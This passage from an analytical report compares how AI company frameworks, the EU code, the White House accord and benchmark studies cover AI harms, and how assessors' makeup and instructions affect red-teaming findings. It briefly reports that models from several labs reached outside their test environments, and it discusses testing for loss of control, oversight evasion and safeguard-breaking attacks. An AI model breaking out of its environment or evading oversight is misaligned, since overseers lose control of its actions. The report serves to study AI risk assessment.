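The newer OpenAI framework also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm than the older one. It uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as severe only under the newer framework.

### Europe's five types of risk and four specified ones

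The European code of practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Each company looks for other risks to add to its list itself, within five broad types that range from public health to society as a whole.

Harms that are not already on the list are much harder to add. Cyberattack is listed before the company starts work, but discrimination, which falls under fundamental rights, must first meet the legal definition of a systemic risk. That definition is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

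Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. They see no reason why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A smaller model deeply embedded in important institutions can fall below this threshold and still do more damage than a larger one that few people use.

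Hacker and colleagues draw on finance, where economists use "systemic risk" for failures that spread from one bank to another. The danger comes more from the connections between banks than from the power of any one bank. An AI model could spread harm similarly. An applicant rejected by one lender's biased model can try another lender, but if every lender uses that model, the applicant has no other lender to try, even though the model is no more biased than before. Hacker and colleagues would judge systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether it is more than the sum of individual harms, whether people can reverse it, and how far it could cascade.

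The EU's Digital Services Act, which predates its AI Act, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four categories of systemic risk: illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, threats to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. An AI developer, by contrast, can argue that effects on fundamental rights fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

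The narrow definition has a rationale, since the AI Act contains separate duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a bank is better placed than a model's developer to check whom it turns down. Hacker and colleagues also report that other scholars fear the broader law's open-ended list and lack of a central definition will lead platforms to negotiate over what the law means and politicians to pressure regulators. Naming fundamental rights ensures that somebody assesses them, but the assessment could still be poor.

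### Government institutes and the White House accord

In 2025, Britain and the United States both narrowed the official remit of their government institutes for testing advanced AI models. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In practice, the British institute's work has been somewhat broader, and includes research on how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

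The British government at least said that bias was out of scope, so readers have no reason to take the institute's silence about it as reassurance. Governments also have an advantage in assessing security risks, because their testers can see classified information that OpenAI says it lacks.

American policy in 2026 has kept the same emphasis. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order President Trump signed in June as focused on cybersecurity. Under the order, the government asks for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

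On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" here is the president's term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the title is broader than it sounds.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent auditor does the same. Fourth, a board committee oversees all of this. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.

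That last promise came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI admitted that their models had reached outside their test environments, so this harm got onto the list after it had happened. A break-in is easy to add because it has a date and an identifiable victim. Waiting for incidents is a poor way to find harms that build up slowly, because they have no clear date or victim.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

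Both the standards and the audits concern whether a company's controls work. None of the four layers requires anyone to check whether the company is controlling the right dangers. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Companies could use that freedom to consider a wider range of dangers, since "alignment" is a broad term and the three named threats are only examples. But if they didn't, an auditor would have no basis in the accord for objecting.

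The lists compare as follows.

| Harm | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Listed, with tiers | Specified | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Listed, with tiers | Specified | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, no threshold of their own | Specified | Not named |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, the rest research only | Listed, with mostly exploratory tiers | Specified | Partly, under "alignment" |
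| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, without tiers | Specified | Not named |
| Discrimination | Outside the framework | Not listed | For the company to consider | Not named |
| Harm to users' mental health | Outside the framework | Not listed | For the company to consider | Not named |

### The risks that policy documents mention least

A wider count suggests that most government lists also leave out some harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, on how well they cover each kind of risk. The five risks covered by the most documents are security vulnerabilities, governance failures, incapable or unreliable models, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five with the least coverage are the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from several AI agents interacting,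 devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

The researchers warn that most of the documents are American proposals, many of them federal, so the ranking doesn't describe AI policy worldwide. The language model also tended to find coverage that wasn't there when a document used governance vocabulary. This error might help explain why governance failures rank second, but it is less likely to explain the bottom of the ranking, because it overstates coverage.

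A harm can rank low without being neglected. Environmental harm may appear in few AI policies because pollution and energy laws already cover power stations. The researchers suggest that the pattern could reflect how mature each topic is, whether legal and technical tools exist for it, and how well it fits established regulatory ideas. A regulator with years of experience enforcing privacy law knows what to write about an AI model's use of personal data, but may not know how to address fifty agents from different companies bargaining with one another.

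The count also suggests that policy documents and company frameworks cover partly different harms. Privacy and unreliable models get plenty of attention in policy documents and almost none in company frameworks. Interacting agents and the concentration of power get little attention in either.

### The case for a short list

Companies and governments can make a good case for short lists, because staff are scarce and a weak study may be worth very little. Suppose a company has 30 assessors and needs six to study a harm well. It can study five harms that well. If it covers fifteen, each harm gets two assessors, and the company may learn nothing reliable about any of them. SaferAI faced this choice in its own assessments. The 2024 one covered all the documents that companies published, but for the next, Stelling and colleagues assessed only frameworks, explaining that "in trading off scope against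 rigor, we prioritized rigor".

There is also a strong case for assigning those scarce staff to the worst harms. A 1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, more than many certain harms would cause. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Testing in advance is also most valuable for harms that can't be reversed. A company can update a chatbot that makes its users miserable, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from each crash, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI accidents might not allow a second attempt.

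A short list is also easier to enforce. If a company promises to hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, outsiders can check whether it kept its promise. It is almost impossible for them to show that a company broke a promise to protect society as a whole. Some scholars whom Hacker and colleagues cite fear that vague duties produce "risk theatre", an appearance of control with little actual control.

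Finally, AI developers share the responsibility for preventing harm with others. Employment tribunals hear discrimination cases, privacy regulators fine companies, and courts award damages for defective products. These bodies have powers and experience that a team of AI testers lacks. Courts can do little about an engineered pandemic, so developers should concentrate on preventing one.

It is hard to dispute that scarce staff limits how many harms a company can test for, but listing a harm takes far less work. A company that has staff for only five studies could still name the ten harms it set aside and explain why. The argument from scarce staff also weakens as the company grows, because assigning a seventh specialist to cyberattacks may achieve less than assigning a first one to a harm nobody has studied.

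The argument for prioritizing irreversible harms depends on companies noticing and repairing the reversible ones. An update helps miserable users only if the company finds out they are miserable. Nine of twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring for new risks after release, so it is at best unproven that they would notice. A reversible harm that nobody detects for five years may do as much damage as a smaller irreversible one.

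Enforceability is a good reason to prefer measurable harms when two harms are otherwise similar, but a weaker reason to assume that a harm's measurability can't change. OpenAI tracked persuasion for more than a year before deciding it didn't belong in the framework, so it had some way of scoring it. Monitoring after release, which OpenAI now prefers for manipulation, is also a form of measurement. A company could commit to a limit on what it finds through monitoring, such as the number of influence campaigns that go undetected for a month, although it would have to estimate that number from the ones it eventually caught.

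The appeal to other laws works best for privacy, where regulators have clear powers and policymakers have written a great deal. It works less well for discrimination, because a job applicant may never learn that a model was involved and so has no reason to complain. It currently hardly works for harms from interacting agents. Few of the policy documents in the MIT count cover these harms, company frameworks focus on one model at a time, and a customer whose agents had colluded with a supplier's would struggle to tell which regulator to call.

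## What counts of AI tests show about coverage

A company's framework may list harms that the company doesn't test for, and may leave out some of the tests it runs. To find out what assessors examine in practice, researchers have counted tests, test questions and published results by type of harm. Coverage matters because companies and governments partly rely on such tests when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

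Two large counts from 2025 seem to contradict each other because the researchers counted different things against different lists. One shows that developers publish little about bias, privacy or energy use. The other shows that most test questions concern factual errors or bias, and almost none concern loss of control.

### A first count in 2023

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, made an early count at Google DeepMind. They gathered every safety evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, provided that someone had already applied it to a generative AI system. They sorted the evaluations by area of harm, by type of output (such as text or audio), and by three layers of analysis:

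- capability, or what the system does on its own;
- human interaction, or what happens to the people who use it;
- systemic impact, or what happens to society, the economy and the environment.

For false information, a capability test measures how often the system makes factual errors. A study of human interaction measures whether people believe the errors, and a study of systemic impact might measure whether the public's trust in news has changed.

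Most of the evaluations were capability tests. About three-quarters dealt with text, four dealt with audio, and none dealt with video. Three of the six areas of harm had especially few evaluations: leaks of private or hazardous information, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and harm to human autonomy. A system harms autonomy when, for example, it gains a user's trust and then nudges the user into unsafe behaviour. Coverage was thin even in the better-studied areas. Of the 83 evaluations of stereotyping and similar harms, 60 dealt only with text.

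Weidinger and colleagues argued that a large number of tests for a harm doesn't prove that testers cover it well, because fifty tests may differ only in their wording. When they found no tests for a harm, they concluded that nobody can currently test for it. That conclusion depends on how thorough their search was, and they did not assume that they had found every test.

### What developers report about social impacts

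*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) counts published results instead of available tests. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources such as research papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from people other than the model's developer.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each report on seven kinds of social impact. For each kind, a report scored 0 if it said nothing and 1 if it made only a vague mention, such as "we check for bias". It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if it explained enough for readers to understand how the developer got the result. When two volunteers scored the same 390 items, they gave identical scores to 85% of them.

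Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gaps varied by subject.

| Social impact | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
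| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

(One third-party study of ten models can contribute ten results.)

The two averages exaggerate the difference between developers and outsiders. A developer's report covers a whole model and scores 0 for every subject it leaves out. The researchers found most third-party papers by searching for each subject by name, so those papers nearly always had something to score. Developers' release reports alone average about 0.56, so the 0.77 appears to include results they published later. Two-thirds of the release-report scores are zeros, and the rest average about 1.7. When developers report on a subject, they therefore give about one point less detail than outsiders, rather than the two points suggested by the averages.

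Third parties can't fill every gap. Many AI companies pay people to label data and read violent or abusive material so the model learns to avoid it. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) mentioned these people's working conditions, and third parties published nothing about those conditions. An outsider can test a model for stereotypes by querying it, but only the developer knows how many labellers it hired, in which countries and for which tasks. Outsiders also struggle to assess energy use if the developer doesn't disclose how much computing it did.

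Third parties also concentrate on popular models. They had published 127 results on sensitive content for Google's models, but only one for several small developers.

### The decline in environmental and bias reporting

Developers used to publish more about environmental impacts. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on this subject, compared with 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025.

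The 2022 quarter included only four models, and many later ones came from developers new to the field, so part of the fall may reflect who was releasing models. To allow for this, Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with their own earlier releases. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

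The decline in bias reporting is less steady. The average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. That last quarter includes only 11 models, too few to call the rise a recovery yet.

All these scores measure what developers publish, which may be less than they test. Some results also come out late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model, by which time many people had already chosen to use it.

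The researchers had a rule for scoring reports disclosing that a test had not been done, but they found no such reports. If a report doesn't mention privacy, the topic could therefore have been deliberately excluded, overlooked, or tested without the results being published.

### The reasons people gave

To find out why results were missing, the researchers interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profit organisations, and three at universities or in civil society, so not all of them could describe a developer's decisions from the inside.

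Several of the reasons given were about how companies would look. One company employee said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. A university researcher thought companies paid more attention to toxic language because it could damage their reputation and was already part of corporate risk management. This fits the finding that sensitive content was the best-reported subject.

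Others pointed to commercial incentives and regulation. One company employee said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

The remaining reasons were practical. Interviewees said they lacked good methods for most of the seven subjects, new methods took a lot of time to design, and non-profits lacked staff. Some firms that rent out computing power won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes it hard to work out a model's environmental impact.

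Some developers were reporting energy use and emissions in 2022, so a lack of methods can't explain why they stopped. Changed incentives are a better explanation, although a developer that has since moved to rented data centres may have less information to report.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in coverage of labour and privacy to a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is only partly convincing. They list three established sets of standards for judging data labellers' working conditions, and a company needs no new method to report how many labellers it hired. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found 112 published measures for privacy. Most assess the data that goes into a system, so they may not show what a chatbot will disclose, but developers could have started with them.

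The interviews suggest motives but don't establish how much each one matters. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts. Their interview guide called for showing people charts of the trends before asking them to explain the trends, so someone who had never noticed a decline could still offer a plausible reason for it.

### Nearly 195,000 test questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) classified all 194,955 questions in six benchmarks using the European code of practice's list of 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (how it tends to behave).

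They began with the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, noted which benchmarks these companies used, and chose five. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer set of expert questions would fit the code better. The largest was MMLU, with 115,700 questions from exams in 57 subjects, followed by BBQ, with 58,492 questions about social bias.

There were too many questions to sort by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared its sorting with that of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

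In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the code concerned hallucination, which is a model's tendency to present false information as fact. Another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance and 17.2% concerned discriminatory bias. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can count in several categories.)

The researchers found very few questions on dangerous abilities: 31 on cyberattack, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and five on autonomy. They found none on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement, automating AI research, or AI systems colluding or coming into conflict with one another.

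The hallucination figure overstates coverage, because more than four-fifths of those questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU. They count as tests of hallucination because a model that gets one wrong has made a false statement, but the error may only show that the model doesn't know the answer. Prandi and colleagues recognise this and regard the 738 relevant questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to provoke false statements, as a much better test.

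The check against human experts also provides little evidence about the rare categories. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 has about a one in twenty chance of including any of them. The zero counts are still believable, because school and university exams rarely include questions about self-replicating software.

### How grouping changed the result for manipulation

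Prandi and colleagues then grouped the capabilities and propensities under the four risks that the European code specifies. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, weapons 1.7%, cyberattack 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%.

The figure for manipulation is so high because the researchers counted every question on hallucination and bias towards it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. This grouping therefore raised coverage of manipulation from almost nothing to nearly 90%. The researchers had to choose some grouping because the code doesn't specify which capabilities belong to which risk. They reasoned that false or biased statements could form part of a manipulation campaign. That is true, but a model's test results are very weak evidence of whether it could run one.

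Even the 0.4% figure for loss of control overstates how well the tests cover it. Of the 844 questions behind that figure, all but 31 concern "misalignment with human intent", and most of those 813 are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

### Why the two counts seem to disagree

The two studies conflict most obviously over bias. Two-thirds of the release reports in the first study contained nothing about bias, but it was one of the three most heavily tested subjects in the second.

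Both findings can be right because Reuel and colleagues measure what developers disclose, while Prandi and colleagues measure what a few well-known benchmarks contain. One of those benchmarks, BBQ, supplied 96% of all the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues found. If a developer releases a model without running BBQ, that count stays the same, but Reuel and colleagues give the developer's report a 0 unless it contains some other work on bias.

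The studies differ on dangerous abilities because of what each left out. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports that developers had produced with the UK's AI Security Institute and with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models. They excluded these reports because the subjects covered, such as biosecurity, were not among the seven social impacts.

Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general benchmarks. Their table of tests used by developers lists SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used, but they left these out of the six. They also knew about METR's and Apollo's tests. They argued that such tests, which are often confidential, are not part of the standard public evidence a regulator could use to compare companies.

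That point about public benchmarks is reasonable, but Prandi and colleagues' sample can't support their further suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous abilities. OpenAI ran its own tests before classifying its Astra model as critical for cyberattack in 2026, so it evidently wasn't relying on 31 benchmark questions.

| | Reuel and colleagues | Prandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
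| What they counted | Published reports and results | Questions in six benchmarks |
| Reference list | Seven social impacts | 22 capabilities and propensities from the EU code |
| Relevant tests they left out | Joint reports with the UK institute, METR and Apollo | Specialist tests of dangerous abilities |
| What looks well covered | Sensitive content | Hallucination, reliability, bias |
| What looks neglected | Labour, privacy, bias | Loss of control, weapons, cyberattack |

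The choice of reference list can even reverse the ranking of two companies, so that each can truthfully claim wider coverage than the other. Suppose one company tests its model for hate speech, cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and a second reports on hate speech, bias, privacy and energy use. The first company covers one of the seven social impacts (14%) and the second covers four (57%). But the first covers three of the EU's four specified risks (75%) and the second covers none.

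Some harms fall outside both lists. Reuel and colleagues included only impacts that someone can assess in a model before it becomes part of a product, and deliberately excluded later effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. The EU's 22 items describe models rather than users. A developer could therefore get full marks on both lists without studying how a chatbot affects a lonely person who talks to it every night. Weidinger and colleagues would have noticed this omission, because their older list included harm to human autonomy and their framework had a separate layer for human interaction.

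### Newer counts

A researcher can partly avoid this dependence on a list by asking whether a test could discover anything new. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, did this for 210 safety benchmarks:

- 170 (81%) test for known risks with prepared questions, such as a fixed set of attempts to get round a model's safeguards.
- 33 search for new examples of risks that people already understand.
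- Five deal with problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers rarely consider, such as a model meeting data unlike its training data.
- Two can reveal risks that nobody had anticipated. One has language models write new tests, and the other has several models interact.

About 1% of these benchmarks can find a new category of harm. This figure probably understates how much searching happens, because a team that explores a model freely for a week may find something new without producing a benchmark. Still, the figure is consistent with the near-zero scores most companies received for commitments to look for unknown risks.

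Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of the risks they don't cover. Reuel and colleagues found even less disclosure in developers' release reports, none of which mentioned a missing test.

Specialist tests now exist for some of the subjects on which Prandi and colleagues found nothing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates benchmark coverage as high for risks from several agents interacting, moderate to high for autonomy and control, and low for risks to the wider environment in which agents operate. Part of the difference between the two studies must come from the 2026 paper's focus on benchmarks for agents instead of general exams, and part may come from newer tests. The studies' samples are too different to tell how much each factor contributed.

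Coverage of interacting agents therefore varies widely by source. Policy documents rarely cover them, company frameworks focus on one model at a time, and the six general benchmarks contain no questions on them, but benchmarks for agents cover them well. Someone at a company might still have to find those benchmarks and decide to run them.

Rismani and colleagues used another reference list, of 11 AI ethics principles. They found 791 measures in 257 papers, and about 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Very few concerned dignity, sustainability or responsibility. Because they started from ethical principles, they were bound to find more about fairness than about hacking, so their result provides little evidence about whether researchers neglect security.

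### What stays the same when the list changes

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues found that most evaluations examined the AI system on its own. Rismani and colleagues found a similar pattern using different categories and a different collection of papers. In their study, 57% of measures assessed the model, 43% its output, and 25% how people interact with the output. (A measure can count more than once.) But they stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so the two studies describe roughly the same period.

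Most evaluations score a single reply to a single prompt. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such tests can miss some harmful behaviour that appears only after several exchanges, as well as harm that comes from repeating replies that are harmless individually. A chatbot telling a user once that it enjoys their company may be harmless, but the same message every night for a year might not be.

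Testers sometimes hold longer conversations with a model, but mostly while playing an attacker who wants to break its safeguards. They can classify a reply as warm or manipulative by reading it, but even with a full transcript, they would have to study the person to find out whether the reply made them dependent or changed a decision.

Ibrahim and colleagues rely partly on the 2023 survey, so they do not independently confirm its result. They also report that some researchers now analyse real chat logs or simulate users over many turns. Once an experiment has linked a behaviour to harm in users, testers can look for that behaviour with a cheap automated test. But the experiment is expensive and has to come first, and a company will pay for it only if the harm is already on its list.

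### How a list becomes a grade

A reference list has more influence when someone builds it into a testing tool. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public website that grades AI models and their developers from F- to A+. The index's categories are the four risks the European code specifies.

The list shapes each stage of the work. The researchers linked public benchmarks to particular harms, linked the harms to the four risks, and kept the 19 benchmarks they judged to give the clearest evidence. They took 1,188 test items from these benchmarks, reworded each item in several ways, placed it in a simulated workplace, and ran it on 18 models. Each developer's overall score is the plain average of its scores for the four risks.

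The code's other risks, such as discrimination and harm to public mental health, have no category in the index, so they can't affect a developer's grade. In the version that Emmerson and colleagues describe, the top developer scored 73.5 and the second 67.5. Suppose the index had a fifth category for users' mental health, and the top developer scored 40 in it and the second 80. Their averages would become 66.8 and 70, and the two developers would swap places. The scores of 40 and 80 are invented, but nobody can use the published grades to rule out such a reversal.

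The researchers warn that the index may represent some harms weakly or not at all, and they have published their code so that others can add benchmarks or change the links. On the website, visitors can see the benchmarks behind each grade, change how much a model's general capability counts towards its score, and switch from a model's average result to its worst results, which lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. None of these settings adds a fifth category. To see the effect of one, someone would have to choose new tests and run them.

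Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the website and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score meant, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and people may misjudge their own understanding. Still, the result resembles those of the fault-tree experiments, in which people readily used the branches they could see and allowed too little for the missing ones.

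## Who assesses AI risk and whether it changes the findings

If the argument about disciplinary framing is right, teams with different training should find different harms in the same system. The experiments closest to testing this varied the assessors' gender, age or ethnicity, but not their discipline.

### What is known about the assessors

Much red teaming relies on shared datasets of prompts written to provoke harmful replies. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) identified 107 such datasets and code repositories. Universities alone produced 39, universities and companies together 34, companies alone 19, and open-source communities 15. The researchers then interviewed 22 people who had made or reused red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, and one was in high school. Nine were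 based in the United States, and none in Africa or Latin America.

The search method may partly explain this uniformity. The researchers searched websites where programmers share data and code, so they were unlikely to find a nurse who tests medical chatbots. They also heard little from companies, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to an interview.

*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including engineers, product managers, outsourced testers and one specialist in risk and crisis management. The researchers excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories, because faulty cloth does not harm users of AI-generated content. The exclusion was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that this study of assessors also began with a choice about which harms to count.

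*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group, 272 experts on AI risk, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% (nine people) at companies that build the most advanced models. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and two people were in Africa. Saeri and colleagues recorded which AI risks the experts knew about but did not publish their academic disciplines, so readers can't tell how many were psychologists or engineers.

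None of these sources provides a reliable count of AI evaluators by discipline. The interview samples are small, and many members of the MIT panel may never have tested a model. A reliable count would need staff lists from AI companies and government institutes. Even basic demographic information is scarce. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) found that very few red-teaming reports describe the people who judged the results. In the earlier exercises they cite, most red teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women.

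### Whether training shapes how testers see their task

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that who assesses AI risk does change the findings. Twenty of their interviewees treated red teaming as a search through an almost endless set of possible prompts for the ones that defeat a model's safeguards. They cared about how many attacks worked and how much of that set they had covered. The other two treated it as classification, deciding in advance what counted as harmful, such as hate speech, and measuring how well they could detect it. The researchers link the search view to a background in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and the classification view to one in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

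The participants' descriptions of their expertise support this only weakly. Just two people named reinforcement learning, so most of the 20 searchers must have arrived at that view some other way. Five named natural language processing, and three of those five were also searchers. Computer scientists with different specialities mostly saw the task alike. Their shared training could explain that, but so could reading the same papers and using the same tools. Interviews with people from other disciplines might have distinguished between the two explanations.

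Both interviewees with the classification view tested longer conversations, as did one other interviewee. Nineteen tested replies to single prompts. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference in testing matters for slow harms such as emotional dependence.

What a field rewards may also influence its members' choices. One interviewee with a machine learning background disliked rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology".

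### Different raters, the same images

Giving everyone the same material makes it easier to isolate the effect of background. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them. They recruited similar numbers from 30 groups, each a combination of gender (two), generation (three) and ethnic group (five). Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, both for how harmful they found the image and for how harmful they thought others would find it.

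The table gives the probability that a member of one group scores an image higher than a member of another. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women score higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters score higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z scores higher than Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. In most groups, raters also agreed with one another barely more than with outsiders. The clearest exception was young Black raters, whose agreement with one another was almost 40% higher than with everyone else.

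Small average differences can still change which images fail a safety check. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary checks, in which a tester averages the scores of about five raters. They compared panels drawn from a single group with panels of everyone else. In the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that the comparison panels passed as safe, or about 5% to 6% of the category's 450 images. These panels found more cases of a harm already on the list but did not add a category. The effect may be smaller for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters.

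Those earlier raters had been trained in a safety policy, so the study also comes close to testing the effect of training. Measured against the diverse pool, the trained raters missed a larger share of harmful images in the bias category than in the sexual or violent ones. But Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

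It is also unclear why the demographic groups differed. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the same experiment in *Just a strange pic*. On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated images as 0.36 points more harmful to others than to themselves, while for women the gap was 0.22 points. Removing 350 sexual or gender-related images barely changed this difference between the sexes, although it should have shrunk if women were reacting to how the images portrayed women. A similar test for race gave a similar result.

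Some differences between raters may not reflect considered views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that prompts with the same dangerous content received harm ratings up to 100 points apart when only the wording differed. Raters who know little about nuclear reactors or hacking may be guessing. On such subjects, one expert could settle a question where ten more lay raters might only add disagreement.

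### Different attackers, the same instructions

Judging a finished image is easier than provoking a harmful reply. Of these studies, the one by Weidinger and colleagues comes closest to varying a red team's makeup while holding its instructions fixed. In January 2024, its 225 participants attacked a language model in 8,360 conversations. Software generated instructions that specified which rule to break, such as the one against hate speech, and sometimes which demographic group to target. When the instructions named a group, the researchers planned for half the attackers to belong to it and half not to. They found no significant difference in how often members and non-members succeeded.

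Members of the targeted groups did judge the results differently. They thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the separate figures are safer to use.)

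Members of a group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's prejudiced remark pass unchallenged. A mixed team could therefore find more within a single harm category than members or outsiders alone.

The attackers' equal success doesn't show that a team's makeup has no effect on scope, because the instructions told each attacker which rule to break, and attackers had little opportunity to name a harm that the rules left out. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, but the researchers reported no lay judgments of the same conversations, so we can't tell what the professionals' training added.

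None of these studies varied the assessors' disciplines while keeping their instructions fixed, so they leave open how much a psychologist would add to a team of engineers. Researchers sometimes write as if the effect of a team's composition were settled. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), for example, asserts that a red team's composition determines which risks it prioritises, but cites earlier work for this and does not test it.

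### What assessors are told to look for

There is better evidence on the effect of instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, which kept the attacker the same and changed only its instructions. The attacker was an AI agent, and the researchers adapted its instructions from five real exercises so that they named different harms. The type of harm named affected the attacker's success rate nearly as much as the choice of model under attack. People may follow instructions less literally than an AI agent does, so the effect on a human team could be smaller. But if it is anywhere near as large, a report's finding of little psychological harm may be due as much to the instructions as to the model.

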